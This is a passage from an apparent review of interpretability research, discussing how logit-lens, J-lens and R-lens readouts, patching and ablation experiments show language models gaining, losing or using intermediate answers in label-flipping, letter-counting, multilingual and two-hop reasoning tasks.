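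Liu's interventions don't depend on the lens. In Pythia 1B, copying the attention outputs of three layers from a run with balanced labels into a run with only "cat" labels raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the balanced run's 0.443. These layers evidently carry the influence of the examples. However, some examples in the balanced prompt were labeled "dog", so the copied vectors may have introduced that word. The result therefore doesn't show that the "cat"-only run already contained a right answer that was being suppressed.

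Ablation gave a different result from patching. Zeroing the heads that most favoured "cat" left the probability of "dog" near zero and also hurt accuracy with balanced labels. Liu suggests that other heads make up for the zeroed ones.

One of Liu's behavioural results suggests that the model copies the latest label. Replacing the last of the eight "cat" examples with a correctly labelled one raised accuracy from 0 to 100 percent, but replacing the first had no effect. Copying would produce this difference, whereas a model that weighed seven examples against one would probably respond similarly to both prompts.

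*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on tasks they need examples to solve. In one task, the model has to infer an arithmetic operation, such as addition, from worked examples, one of which uses a different operation. A single bad example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average across models and tasks. In Qwen3-4B, 81 percent of the resulting errors on the arithmetic task followed the operation in the bad example.

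When the model was asked to name the operation, the logit lens showed both the right and wrong operations gaining probability in the late layers. With one bad example, the right operation ended at 0.39 and the wrong one at 0.22. On average, the right operation never took a clear early lead and then lost it. The default explanation predicts this, because a model that performs at chance without examples has no default to fall back on. However, averages can hide reversals on single prompts.

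Jiao and colleagues then masked five to ten heads at a time. Masking early and middle-layer heads that responded strongly to the bad example improved performance by up to 11.1 percent in relative terms, and masking late heads that shifted away from the right operation improved it by up to 10.3 percent. Masking random heads made performance worse. But in Qwen3-4B, no choice of heads improved performance by more than 2 percent. The early heads mattered about as much as the late ones, so the damage doesn't come only from a late step that selects the wrong answer.

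Copying is probably not the only reason right answers are lost. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that accuracy with worked examples depends more on heads that carry a compact representation of the task than on heads that continue repeated text. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition examples whose answers are off by one and identified two more groups of heads involved in handling false examples. Either finding could help explain why removing five heads closed less than half the gap in GPT-J.

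### How many letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) claim in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that models also lose right answers when nothing in the prompt is misleading. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while Llama models spread their answers about evenly.

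Yet the models' states contained the count. Linear probes on the word's last token recovered it with more than 80 percent accuracy at most layers, including for words not in their training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Datta and colleagues report that the count was readable whether or not the model answered correctly.

This is strong evidence that the models encode the letters of a word, but a probe can find information that the unembedding can't decode. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens partly for this reason. A right count that only a probe can find was never a leading answer in their sense.

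For the second half of their claim, that late components suppress the right count, Datta and colleagues tracked the gap between the probability of the model's eventual answer and that of the correct one:

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{observed}) - P(\text{correct})$$

They computed this at each layer for about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the attention heads in the last layer by 9, and the last MLP by 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the last MLP widened it by 7.5 points and the last attention heads by only 0.2.

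The gap between the probabilities of the wrong and right answers can widen without the model suppressing the right one. On prompts that the model gets wrong, the wrong answer must end with the higher probability, so the gap has to grow if both answers have almost no probability in the middle layers. Suppose "1" and the correct answer, "2", each have 1 percent at a middle layer, and the model ends with 50 percent for "1" and 30 percent for "2". The gap has grown by 20 points, but the right answer has become 30 times as likely.

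Qwen often answers 1, so a simpler explanation may be that its last layers raise the score of "1" for every word. That would widen the gap between "1" and the right answer whenever the right answer is 2 or 3, even if no component responds to the right count. GPT-2's last normalization step similarly favours common tokens.

One patching result does point to a component that works against the right answer. Datta and colleagues copied the output of one late head in Qwen2.5-3B from a run on the original question into a run on an altered one. This lowered the model's preference for the original question's answer by 10 to 15 percent of the difference between the two runs. But they had selected pairs in which the model favored the right count on the original question. The head works against the right answer even in these cases, so this effect alone can't explain why the model fails on other words.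 Datta and colleagues didn't run the most direct test, which would have been to remove the late components and see whether accuracy improved.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) has a better design for detecting suppression than the counting study because it measures how far a word's probability would otherwise have risen. It told a 28-layer model not to use a particular word and compared each prompt with a version that lacked the instruction. Without the instruction, the word's probability rose in almost the same way on prompts where the model obeyed the instruction when given it and on prompts where it failed to. With the instruction, the two groups separated only from layer 22 onward.

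### Tempting answers that come first

Later layers can also replace a wrong answer with a right one. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested models on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, many people halve the 60-day total and answer 30 days, but the right answer is 59. Hu and Franke (2024) applied the logit lens to such puzzles in *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*. Their results suggest that early layers favor the intuitive answer even when the model's final answer is correct.

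Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, followed this up with 18 language models of 124 million to 405 billion parameters. They asked for the capital of Illinois, for example, which is Springfield, although Chicago is far larger. At each layer they computed $d_\ell$, the log probability of the right answer minus that of the tempting one, and from it a "change of mind" score:

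$$\mathrm{CoM} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_\ell d_\ell \ge 0\\ \min(0, d_L) - \min_\ell d_\ell & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $d$ falls to −2 in the middle and ends at +1, the score is 2. If it ends at −1.5, Chicago is still more likely than Springfield, but the score is 0.5 because the gap has narrowed. The score also doesn't measure how likely either answer is. $d$ can be −2 even when Chicago has a probability of one in 100,000 and Springfield one in 740,000, and neither is close to being the model's answer.

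The score was higher when there was a tempting wrong answer, both for capitals and for unusual animals such as whales, which people might mistake for fish. Medium-sized models had the highest scores. On capitals, OLMo-2 13B ranked the big city above the capital in its middle layers but below it at the end. The smallest GPT-2 ranked the big city higher throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B ranked the capital higher throughout.

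Word frequency could produce much of this. Chicago is both the tempting answer and the more common word. In the comparison items, such as Paris against Marseille, the more common word is the right answer. A readout that starts with the more common word would therefore look like a change of mind on the Chicago item and like steady confidence on the comparison items.

Two other tasks help test the frequency explanation, because each answer word is right for some items and the tempting wrong answer for others. In one, the model reads a sentence that reveals a carpenter's gender and completes another with "woman" or "man". In the other, it judges whether an argument is "valid" or "invalid". A constant preference for one word should largely cancel out in these tasks, and the change-of-mind score was not generally higher for items with a tempting wrong answer. This supports the frequency explanation,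 although these tasks also require more reasoning than the others.

Hu and colleagues also measured the layer from which a model consistently preferred the right answer. In all the tasks, this layer generally came later when there was a tempting wrong answer. But they assigned the last layer to any item on which the model never settled on the right answer, so more errors would also raise the average layer.

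Measures of how the readout changes across layers helped predict human accuracy and response times, beyond what the final probabilities predicted. Some of the same items may therefore be hard for both people and models. This doesn't show that people and models process those items alike, since a very common wrong answer could make an item hard for each in a different way.

These results and those of Halawi and colleagues could have the same explanation. In both, the early readout may reflect a familiar association, such as Illinois with Chicago or praise with "positive". Later layers then add more specific information from the model's memory or from the prompt, which corrects the answer about Illinois but makes the answer about the film review wrong.

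### Rejected, replaced or outvoted

In the experiments with swapped labels, the misleading examples come before the new text, so they are already in the prompt when the model forms a default answer. But the default can form at an earlier layer than those where the last position takes in the examples' labels. That would explain why correctly and incorrectly labeled examples give similar accuracy up to the critical layer.

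In a control that supports this, Halawi and colleagues replaced the film-review labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", which have no connection to whether a review is favourable. Early layers did better than chance despite the swapped examples when the labels were the ordinary words, but not when they were A and B. The early right answer evidently depended on what the label words mean, as we would expect if it were a default.

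The ablations show that late heads override this default by adding to the wrong label's score. Suppose, for example, that the early layers of GPT-J give the right label a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 1. If these were the only two options, the right label would have a probability of 88 percent. Late heads then copy the wrong label from the examples and add 5 to its score, bringing it to 6. The right label's probability falls to 5 percent, although its own score is still 3. Removing the copying heads would bring the probability back to 88 percent.

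In this example the right answer loses without being rejected, which fits the GPT-J results well. Removing GPT-J's late attention heads improved its answers when the examples in the prompt had wrong labels. It had little effect when the labels were right, because copying a right label only adds to a score that is already ahead. Of the three explanations, the ablations best support the one in which separate contributions are added to a default. This evidence is strongest for GPT-J and explains only part of the lost accuracy.

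These results don't rule out rejection, because removing a head that compares the right label with the wrong one could have the same effect as removing a head that only copies. An experimenter could test for this difference by weakening the right label's component just before the critical layer and measuring how strongly the five heads then promote the wrong label. If the heads only copy, their output should stay the same. The edit would have to preserve the information about the text's class, because the heads can't find the labels of other vegetables without the information that a beet is a vegetable.

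## Decoded words that are present but not used: experiments with languages

A model that continues a Spanish text has to use the fact that the text is Spanish, but it might not use the word "Spanish", even when a lens decodes that word from its middle layers. Languages are useful for testing this because an experimenter can replace the decoded name with "French" and see which answers change.

### English words between two other languages

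This question first arose in 2024, when Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens to decode the middle layers of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and found English words while the model was translating between other languages. Later papers interpret this result in opposite ways. *The Latin Substrate* cites it as evidence that models process other languages through English, while Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, cite it as evidence for concepts that belong to no particular language.

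The readout alone can't settle this, because a lens can only output tokens. No token stands for the concept of water independent of language, so a state that held only the concept would decode to whichever word had the best-matching vector. Suppose a state's three components represent the concept of water, English and French. The vector for "water" is (1, 0.5, 0), and the vector for the French word "eau" is (0.9, 0, 0.5). In the state (10, 0, 0), "water" scores 10 and "eau" scores 9, so "water" gets 73 percent of the probability that the two share. If later layers add 4 units of French, "eau" rises to 11 and gets the 73 percent instead. The readout changes from English to French as if the model had translated the word, even though the state never had an English component.

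Nanda suggests that English tokens might rank first in such near-ties because they are more common, so their vectors may be slightly longer. Longer vectors produce more extreme scores, which reach the top of the ranking more often.

Schut and colleagues argue that models do make their main word choices in English. They applied the logit lens to four open models while they wrote in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers at the positions where it wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". No English equivalents appeared for the grammatical words "du" and "le". When Gemma-2-27B wrote in Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71 percent of its words. The figure was only 41 percent for Aya-23-35B, the model with the most multilingual training.

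The difference between nouns and grammatical words fits both interpretations. A lens could decode the concept shared by "water" and "eau" as the English word, but "du" has no exact English equivalent.

Schut and colleagues therefore also used steering vectors to change the model's internal states. To make a model write about love, for example, they subtracted its state for "hate" from its state for "love" and added the difference to its state while it wrote. They counted an attempt as successful if the sentence was coherent and contained the target word. Vectors from English text worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues reason that if the model used a space common to all languages, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

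That assumes the vectors are equally accurate. Models see far more English than Dutch, so an English text may give a less noisy estimate of a direction that all languages share. Averaging the vectors from several other languages would reduce the noise, and if the average worked as well as the English vector, noise would be enough to explain the advantage of English. In a similar experiment in 2024, Dumas and colleagues found evidence for concepts shared across languages by copying states between translation prompts. They could change the concept that a model translated without changing the output language, and averaging a concept's state over several languages improved the translation.

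Another experiment by Schut and colleagues points the same way. If a state is the sum of a fact and a language, then mixing the states for the same question in Dutch and English should leave the fact intact:

$$\alpha\,(h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{Dutch}}) + (1-\alpha)\,(h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{English}}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English}}$$

The models still named the right capital from such mixtures, with an accuracy between their accuracies for the two languages. They also leaned towards answering in English. They therefore seem to represent the fact in the same way in both languages, but to favour English when putting it into words.

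Gurnee and colleagues edited the decoded English words themselves, which neither of these experiments did. They used a question in Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". The J-lens decoded the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, alongside the Chinese answer 大 (big). When the researchers replaced the components for the English words with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 (long).

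Later layers evidently use the component that decodes as "big". But the vectors for "big" and 大 probably overlap, as Nanda points out for translations in general, so the swap may have changed a concept that both words share. To test whether the model uses English in particular, one could swap only the part of the "big" vector that is missing from the vectors for its translations. If the Chinese answer still changed, that would be good evidence that the model uses English to produce it.

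Gurnee and colleagues also found components that seem to turn a shared concept into a French word. The J-lens decoded the input side of one component as "water", "água", "eau" and "aigua", together with common French words such as "avec", and its output side as "eau". However, the input side would produce a similar list if the component read only the English word and the other words' vectors overlapped with that word's vector.

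Translation seems to depend on what the J-lens decodes, whether or not those words are really English. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then translated much worse than the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5. Its scores for classifying sentiment, judging grammar and answering multiple-choice questions barely changed, so the edit had not simply impaired the model in general.

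### Latin letters on the way to another script

When the task concerns spelling, the decoded words may not be English. *The Latin Substrate* studied transliteration, writing a word in a different script. Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. In the middle and upper layers, the logit lens decoded "ka", "adu" and "va" before the matching Devanagari characters. These pieces spell the Malayalam word "kaduva" in Latin letters.

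When the model translates, the lens shows an English word, while when it transliterates, the lens shows sounds written in Latin letters. We would see both results if the hidden state represented what the task requires, which is meaning for translation and sound for transliteration, and the tokens that best matched it happened to be in Latin script.

The study also identified five late attention heads that control the choice of script. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts in Latin letters and replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on the same prompts in Devanagari. When they did this at every generated token, the model always answered in Devanagari. When they did it only at the first token, the model switched to Devanagari 36 percent of the time. Replacing the outputs of five randomly chosen heads did not have this effect.

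These heads affect which script the model writes in, but the result doesn't show that the model needs the Latin pieces as an intermediate step. To test that, an experimenter could replace "ka" with "ma" in the middle layers and see whether the model then writes the Devanagari letter for "ma".

### One name in four kinds of task

Gurnee and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model uses a decoded word. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named, and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. For the last task, they inserted a sentence in another language.

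They then swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for a different language, at every token of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage when they swapped Spanish for French:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
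| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all four kinds of task. The swap changed the answer on essentially every trial when the model had to name the language or reason about it, but had almost no effect when it had to continue the passage or detect the foreign sentence.

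The model therefore used the same word as an intermediate step in some tasks but not in others, although the word was decoded about equally often in both. Nobody could have told from the readout in which tasks the model used it.

A failed swap is normally weak evidence, because the lens vector may be slightly wrong. Here, the same vectors worked on the same passages in a different task, so a bad vector is an unlikely explanation. Eight passages is a small sample, but if all eight answers changed in one task and none in another, a random division of the 16 results between the two tasks would produce that split only once in 12,870 times.

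The location of the swap limits the conclusion more than the number of passages does. The researchers swapped the language's name only at the question tokens and left the passage alone, so the model could still get the language from the passage when it continued the text. The experiment shows that the continuation doesn't depend on the name at the question tokens, but it could still depend on the name at earlier positions. However, the model could also have used the passage when it was asked to name the language, and in that case it followed the swapped name.

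Two more measurements would strengthen the negative results. A continuation can remain fluent Spanish even if the swap makes French words slightly more likely, so the probability of French words would be a more sensitive measure than the text. For the foreign sentence, the right answer was "yes" both before and after the swap, so an entirely Spanish passage would be a better test. If the model compared the text with the decoded name, changing the name to French should make it report a change of language that isn't there.

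The model presumably still uses information about the passage's language when it continues the text, since it could hardly write fluent Spanish otherwise. It probably represents the language in a second form that the swap didn't change.

### A number that appears only when the task needs it

In the language experiment, the J-lens decoded a word that the model didn't use. Gurnee and colleagues also found a case where the model used information that the J-lens didn't decode.

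The researchers showed Claude a text with line breaks at a regular width. To continue it, a model has to keep track of how many characters fit on a line. They asked Claude to continue the text, to state the length of a line, or to give the first letter of that number. They also swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, at every position in the prompt.

In one example, the model continued the text and broke the line at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the readouts and the swap didn't move the break. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. After the swap, it answered 65. When they asked for the first letter of the length, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model didn't have to write a number. The swap changed its answer from F to S, as expected if "forty"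 became "sixty".

The results were similar across 11 passages. Numbers were almost absent from the readouts when the model continued the text, more common when it had to state the length, and most common when it had to give the first letter. In both question tasks, the answers reliably changed to match the swapped number.

The model broke the line correctly even though the J-lens showed no number, so it must have been tracking the length in some other form. The swap's failure to move the line break is weaker evidence, because a swap exchanges the amounts of two components and changes almost nothing if the state contains almost none of either.

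Gurnee and colleagues suggest a rule that would explain both experiments. A model needs the decodable form when it must pass information to whatever operation the prompt calls for, such as finding the first letter of a number. Routine operations, such as breaking a line, can use a specialized form. However, the researchers can't predict which form the model will use for a new task. The rule also doesn't explain why the name of the language appeared just as often in tasks that didn't use it.

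### Readouts that depend on the question

The same text can produce different readouts depending on the question in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a sentence whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and the word "adjective" never ranked among the J-lens's top ten tokens. When they asked what part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same sentence. The model must have had the grammatical information in both cases, because the next word it gave was an adjective.

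An instruction can also make a word appear in the readout that wrongly describes the text. In another experiment, the researchers showed Claude a JavaScript program and told it to imagine that the program was in Python. To see whether the model now represented the code differently, they compared the J-lens's score for "python" with the output of a probe that separates real Python from other code, after removing the part of the probe that J-lens vectors could account for.

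They repeated this for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts in each category. Telling the model to imagine a property typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations, while the probe stayed within about one standard deviation of its normal value. Text that actually had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. A sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list.

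So "python" could appear in the readout because the prompt mentions Python, even though the model still represents the code as JavaScript. Someone who saw only the readout might wrongly conclude that the model was deliberating between the two languages.

How a model uses a decoded word can also change with depth. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one that implied France by describing a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction between 38 and 54 percent of the model's depth barely affected its ability to name France, so the model didn't need the direction there for that task. But when the model was supposed to name another country, removing the direction made it about five times as likely to say France by mistake.

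Removing the direction from layers between 75 and 92 percent of the model's depth made the model less likely to say France in both tasks. A control that weakened another country's direction by the same amount had a much smaller effect on avoidance. These results, from 63 items, are good evidence that one decoded word can have different functions at different layers. They also show why a word tested in only one task could seem unused.

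### Missing words and unreadable layers

These conclusions depend on the J-lens, which has several known weaknesses. One is that its vocabulary is limited to single tokens. "Spanish" and "French" are single tokens in Claude's vocabulary, so swapping them was simple. But many models split numbers into separate digits, as Nanda notes, so repeating the line-length experiment on those models would require a different method.

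In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) measured how much a decoder misses when its vocabulary is limited to single tokens. For a question about the boundary around a black hole, the J-lens gave only "black", at rank 8, in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Their method uses such fragments and the prompt to propose longer phrases, then checks how well each phrase matches the model's internal state. Across five open models, tested on 2,400 prompts each, the method ranked the right phrase in the top ten for an average of 36.6 percent of prompts.

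Most failures came from the search for phrases. When the researchers added the correct phrase to the candidates, the method ranked it in the top ten for at least 80 percent of prompts on every model. The states therefore seem to contain many concepts that a list of single tokens shows only in fragments.

Even for single tokens, swaps work better for some words than others. Gurnee and colleagues changed the subject of simple questions, for example from France to China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. The expected answer appeared in 76 of 192 swaps, including 42 of 48 for countries but none for small numbers. Swaps failed mainly where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. Finding no effect from swapping a number is therefore much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it than finding no effect from swapping a country.

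Readouts from the first third of Claude's layers usually make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues also found unreadable lists at some later positions. They don't know whether these come from noise in the method or from concepts without a single-token name.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) argues that early layers are unreadable largely because of the lens. To build a J-lens, researchers calculate slopes backwards from the top of the model to the layer they want to read, and errors can build up on the way. The R-lens uses the same procedure and leaves the model's own computation unchanged, but it simplifies some of the slopes. For example, it treats the rescaling factor in each normalization step as a constant.

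In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens decoded "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens did so only from layer 14. On average across five kinds of test, the R-lens decoded more of the expected words than the J-lens in all but the smallest models.

Part of this improvement could still be an artifact of projection. At layer 2, the state at "sushi" may contain little beyond the word itself, whose vector could point partly towards "Japan". The R-lens study also removed each lens's direction for the unspoken word on 30 questions, and removing the R-lens's direction usually reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens's. This suggests that the R-lens finds directions that matter to the answer, but the concern about overlap remains, since deleting "Japan" could also delete part of a related concept. The J-lens's unreadable output at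 early layers is therefore poor evidence that those layers contain nothing that words could describe.

### Replications on open models

Outsiders can't repeat the original experiments on Anthropic's models, which are closed. Nanda replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda was convinced that models store intermediate results in a form the J-lens can partly read, but wasn't convinced of every detail about that form's properties. Nanda also expects many false positives and recommends the J-lens mainly for generating hypotheses.

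That fits the language experiment well. If "Spanish" appears in a readout, the model may be using it, but the experimenter still has to test that with a swap, separately for each task.

Gong and colleagues have since applied the J-lens to five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the R-lens study compared the J-lens and R-lens on several more. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* (2026) provides ready-made lenses for eight open models. Each averages over only 25 texts, compared with Anthropic's thousand. That is probably enough, because Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens made from ten texts was already better at finding unspoken intermediate results than the logit lens or tuned lens. *WorkspaceBench* (2026) adds 3,356 questions for testing how well such tools read a model's intermediate results.

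These efforts make it unlikely that the J-lens works only on Claude. But such tests often score whether a lens finds the expected word. For example, the R-lens study's multilingual test checks whether the lens finds the English word "small" when the model processes a Spanish question about the opposite of "grande". A lens could pass that test even if the model didn't use "small".

### Whether next-token recovery is a fair test

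The J-lens did badly in the beginner's GPT-2 replication mentioned earlier. The main test was how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would output next. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. On GPT-2 medium, according to the post, it did better at only one of 23 layers, where the two lenses' median ranks differed by one place. Using 150 texts instead of 30 to build the lens made almost no difference.

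Next-token recovery is not a fair test of what the J-lens is for. A lens that prints "spider" when the next token is "8" fails this test even if "spider" is the word the model is using. The J-lens was also mostly worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token on Claude, so the GPT-2 result is consistent with the original study on this point.

The replication also tested tokens up to five positions further on, which is closer to the purpose of a lens that averages over later positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens again did worse than the logit lens, by 8 to 9 nats (units of natural-log probability). This result is harder to dismiss, but the measure also penalizes overconfidence. A uniform guess among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens scores −10.8 nats, so the J-lens did worse than a uniform guess unless the logit lens averaged better than about −2 nats, or a probability of about 13 percent.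 The logit lens seems unlikely to have done that well on words several positions ahead. A lens can score this badly by concentrating its probability on the wrong words, even if it ranks the right ones fairly high.

The recipe for building the J-lens also matters more on GPT-2 than on Claude. On GPT-2, leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved the lens's median rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, though it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. On Claude, leaving out the first few tokens did not meaningfully improve the lens. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so the J-lens has less to correct there.

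The GPT-2 result is good evidence that the J-lens predicts upcoming text poorly in small models, but it doesn't show whether the lens can find words that those models use without outputting them. To test that, an experimenter would need questions that have a known, unstated intermediate step and that GPT-2 answers correctly. The experimenter would then replace the decoded word with another and check whether the answer changes as predicted. GPT-2 may be too small to answer enough of these questions correctly.

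## The unspoken middle step of two-hop questions

To answer "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", a model has to get from webs to spiders and then from spiders to eight. Researchers call this a two-hop question and the unstated middle item, here "spider", the bridge entity. The bridge entity isn't in the question or the answer, so a lens that outputs it isn't repeating the prompt or predicting the next word.

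The model's answer also seems to depend on the middle step. Claude could continue a Spanish text without using the decoded word "Spanish", but it is harder to see how a model could say how many legs an unnamed animal has without identifying it as a spider. Two-hop questions are therefore a good place to look for decoded words that a model uses. The main complication is that a model can sometimes guess the answer without taking the middle step.

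### Recall and use in Llama 2

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested the two hops separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One of their 45,595 prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder and the answer is his mother, Lula.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller" and checked whether the log probability was higher for the original prompt. At the best layer, it was higher for 71, 72 and 78 percent of prompts in the three models, from smallest to largest, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

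A song title alone might bring its singer to the top, even if the model hadn't processed the words "the singer of". In a stricter comparison, Yang and colleagues kept the title and changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The figures in this comparison were 63, 64 and 76 percent.

For the second hop, they tested whether strengthening the bridge makes the model answer as if the prompt had named Stevie Wonder. They nudged the state $h_\ell$ in the direction that most increased the recall score $R$:

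$$\hat h_\ell(\alpha) = h_\ell + \alpha\,\nabla_{h_\ell} R(h_\ell)$$

They then checked whether a tiny increase in $\alpha$ brought the model's output closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, it did so for 64, 65 and 61 percent of prompts, compared with 50 percent in an untrained model. Larger models recalled the bridge more often but were no better at using it by this measure, which counts a small improvement the same as a large one.

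In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on up to 46 percent of prompts, compared with 25 percent by chance. This adds little to the separate results, because both tests could succeed on up to 0.71 × 0.64 = 45 percent of prompts even if success on one were unrelated to success on the other. The evidence was much stronger for some types of question. In the largest model, both tests succeeded on more than 64 percent of prompts for 12 of the 52 types.

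### Answers that don't need the bridge

A prompt might ask where the Summer Olympics took place in Scarlett Johansson's birth year and end with "the country of". The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could give this answer without using the bridge, because Johansson's name often appears near "United States" in its training text, or because "United States" often follows "the country of".

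*Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) looked for the source of such shortcuts in two large text collections, Wikipedia and Dolma. For each of 3,000 chains of facts, it counted how often the first and last items occurred together. Pairs that often occurred together tended to have an obvious direct connection, which a model could learn without the steps in between.

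Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, searched about 4.8 billion documents and built a test only from questions whose first item and answer never appeared in the same document. They also excluded questions that a model might guess without using the first item. By their analysis, 85 percent of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts.

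The study tested 41 models and scored each only on questions for which it knew both separate facts. Without writing out any steps, the best models answered more than 80 percent correctly when the bridge was a country, but only about 6 percent when it was a year. The country figure is based on only 166 of the 7,232 questions, while 6,975 have a year as the bridge. The models did much better on all kinds of bridge when they could write out their reasoning.

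Yang and colleagues also found the bridge in the models' states more often for the kinds of question that models answered well. We would expect this if the models use the bridge, but decoding the bridge doesn't guarantee that the model used it to reach a particular answer. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, asked Llama 2 7B for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer. The model answered Italy instead of England, the correct answer. The logit lens showed the bridge, "association football", in the middle layers, though more weakly than when the question named the sport. The model had apparently linked Chinaglia directly to Italy.

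### Erasing the bridge

Li and colleagues also tested whether the bridge affects the answer. At the last token of the question, the bridge's average probability in the logit lens peaked at an earlier layer than the answer's. They rescaled both curves from 0 to 1, so the comparison shows when each word peaked but not how strongly it appeared.

They then edited the state so that the bridge's tokens would have the lowest score in the vocabulary while all other scores stayed the same. With $s$ for the original scores and $s^*$ for the desired ones, the edit is

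$$h^* = h + W_U^{+}(s^* - s)$$

where $W_U^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the unembedding. From the effect on the answer's probability, Li and colleagues concluded that the bridge helps cause the answer.

The edit is less precise than it looks from the formula. A vocabulary has many more tokens than the state has dimensions, so usually no state has exactly the desired scores. The pseudoinverse finds the closest fit, which also changes the scores of words whose vectors overlap with the bridge's, and these may include the answer. Lowering the bridge to the bottom of the ranking also pushes the state away from the bridge rather than just removing it.

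### When the bridge arrives too late

A model may correctly answer who performed "Imagine" and who John Lennon's spouse was, but still fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposed an explanation based on the order of the layers. Suppose the layers that can look up Lennon's spouse are all in the first half of the model. If the model identifies Lennon only in the second half, those layers have already run and can't use the result.

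Biran and colleagues started with 82,020 questions and removed those that a model answered correctly even without the song or without the words "the performer of". They then compared the questions a model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it could supply both facts. To decode the bridge, they used Patchscopes, which copies a state into a second run, where the model generates a description of it.

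In Llama 2 13B, Patchscopes first found the bridge at layer 7.7 on average, at the end of the phrase that describes it. It first found the answer at layer 16.9, at the last token of the question. Blocking attention from the earlier position to the last one often changed the output, mostly in the middle layers. This fits a sequence in which the model identifies the bridge, passes information about it to the end of the question, and looks up the answer there.

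They also tried to correct the wrong answers. They recorded a state at a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer in a new run on the same question, and let the model continue. This technique, called back-patching, passes the state through some layers a second time. The table shows how often Patchscopes found the bridge and how often back-patching corrected a wrong answer.

| Model | Bridge found, right answers | Bridge found, wrong answers | Repaired from the end of the description | Repaired from the last token |
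|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 63% | 62% |

In half of these models, Patchscopes found the bridge about as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right. Finding a bridge is therefore weak evidence that the model will use it. The timing only partly supports the idea that models fail because the bridge appears too late. When the answer was wrong, the bridge appeared later in four of the six models, but the delay was never more than three layers, and in Llama 2 7B it was less than one.

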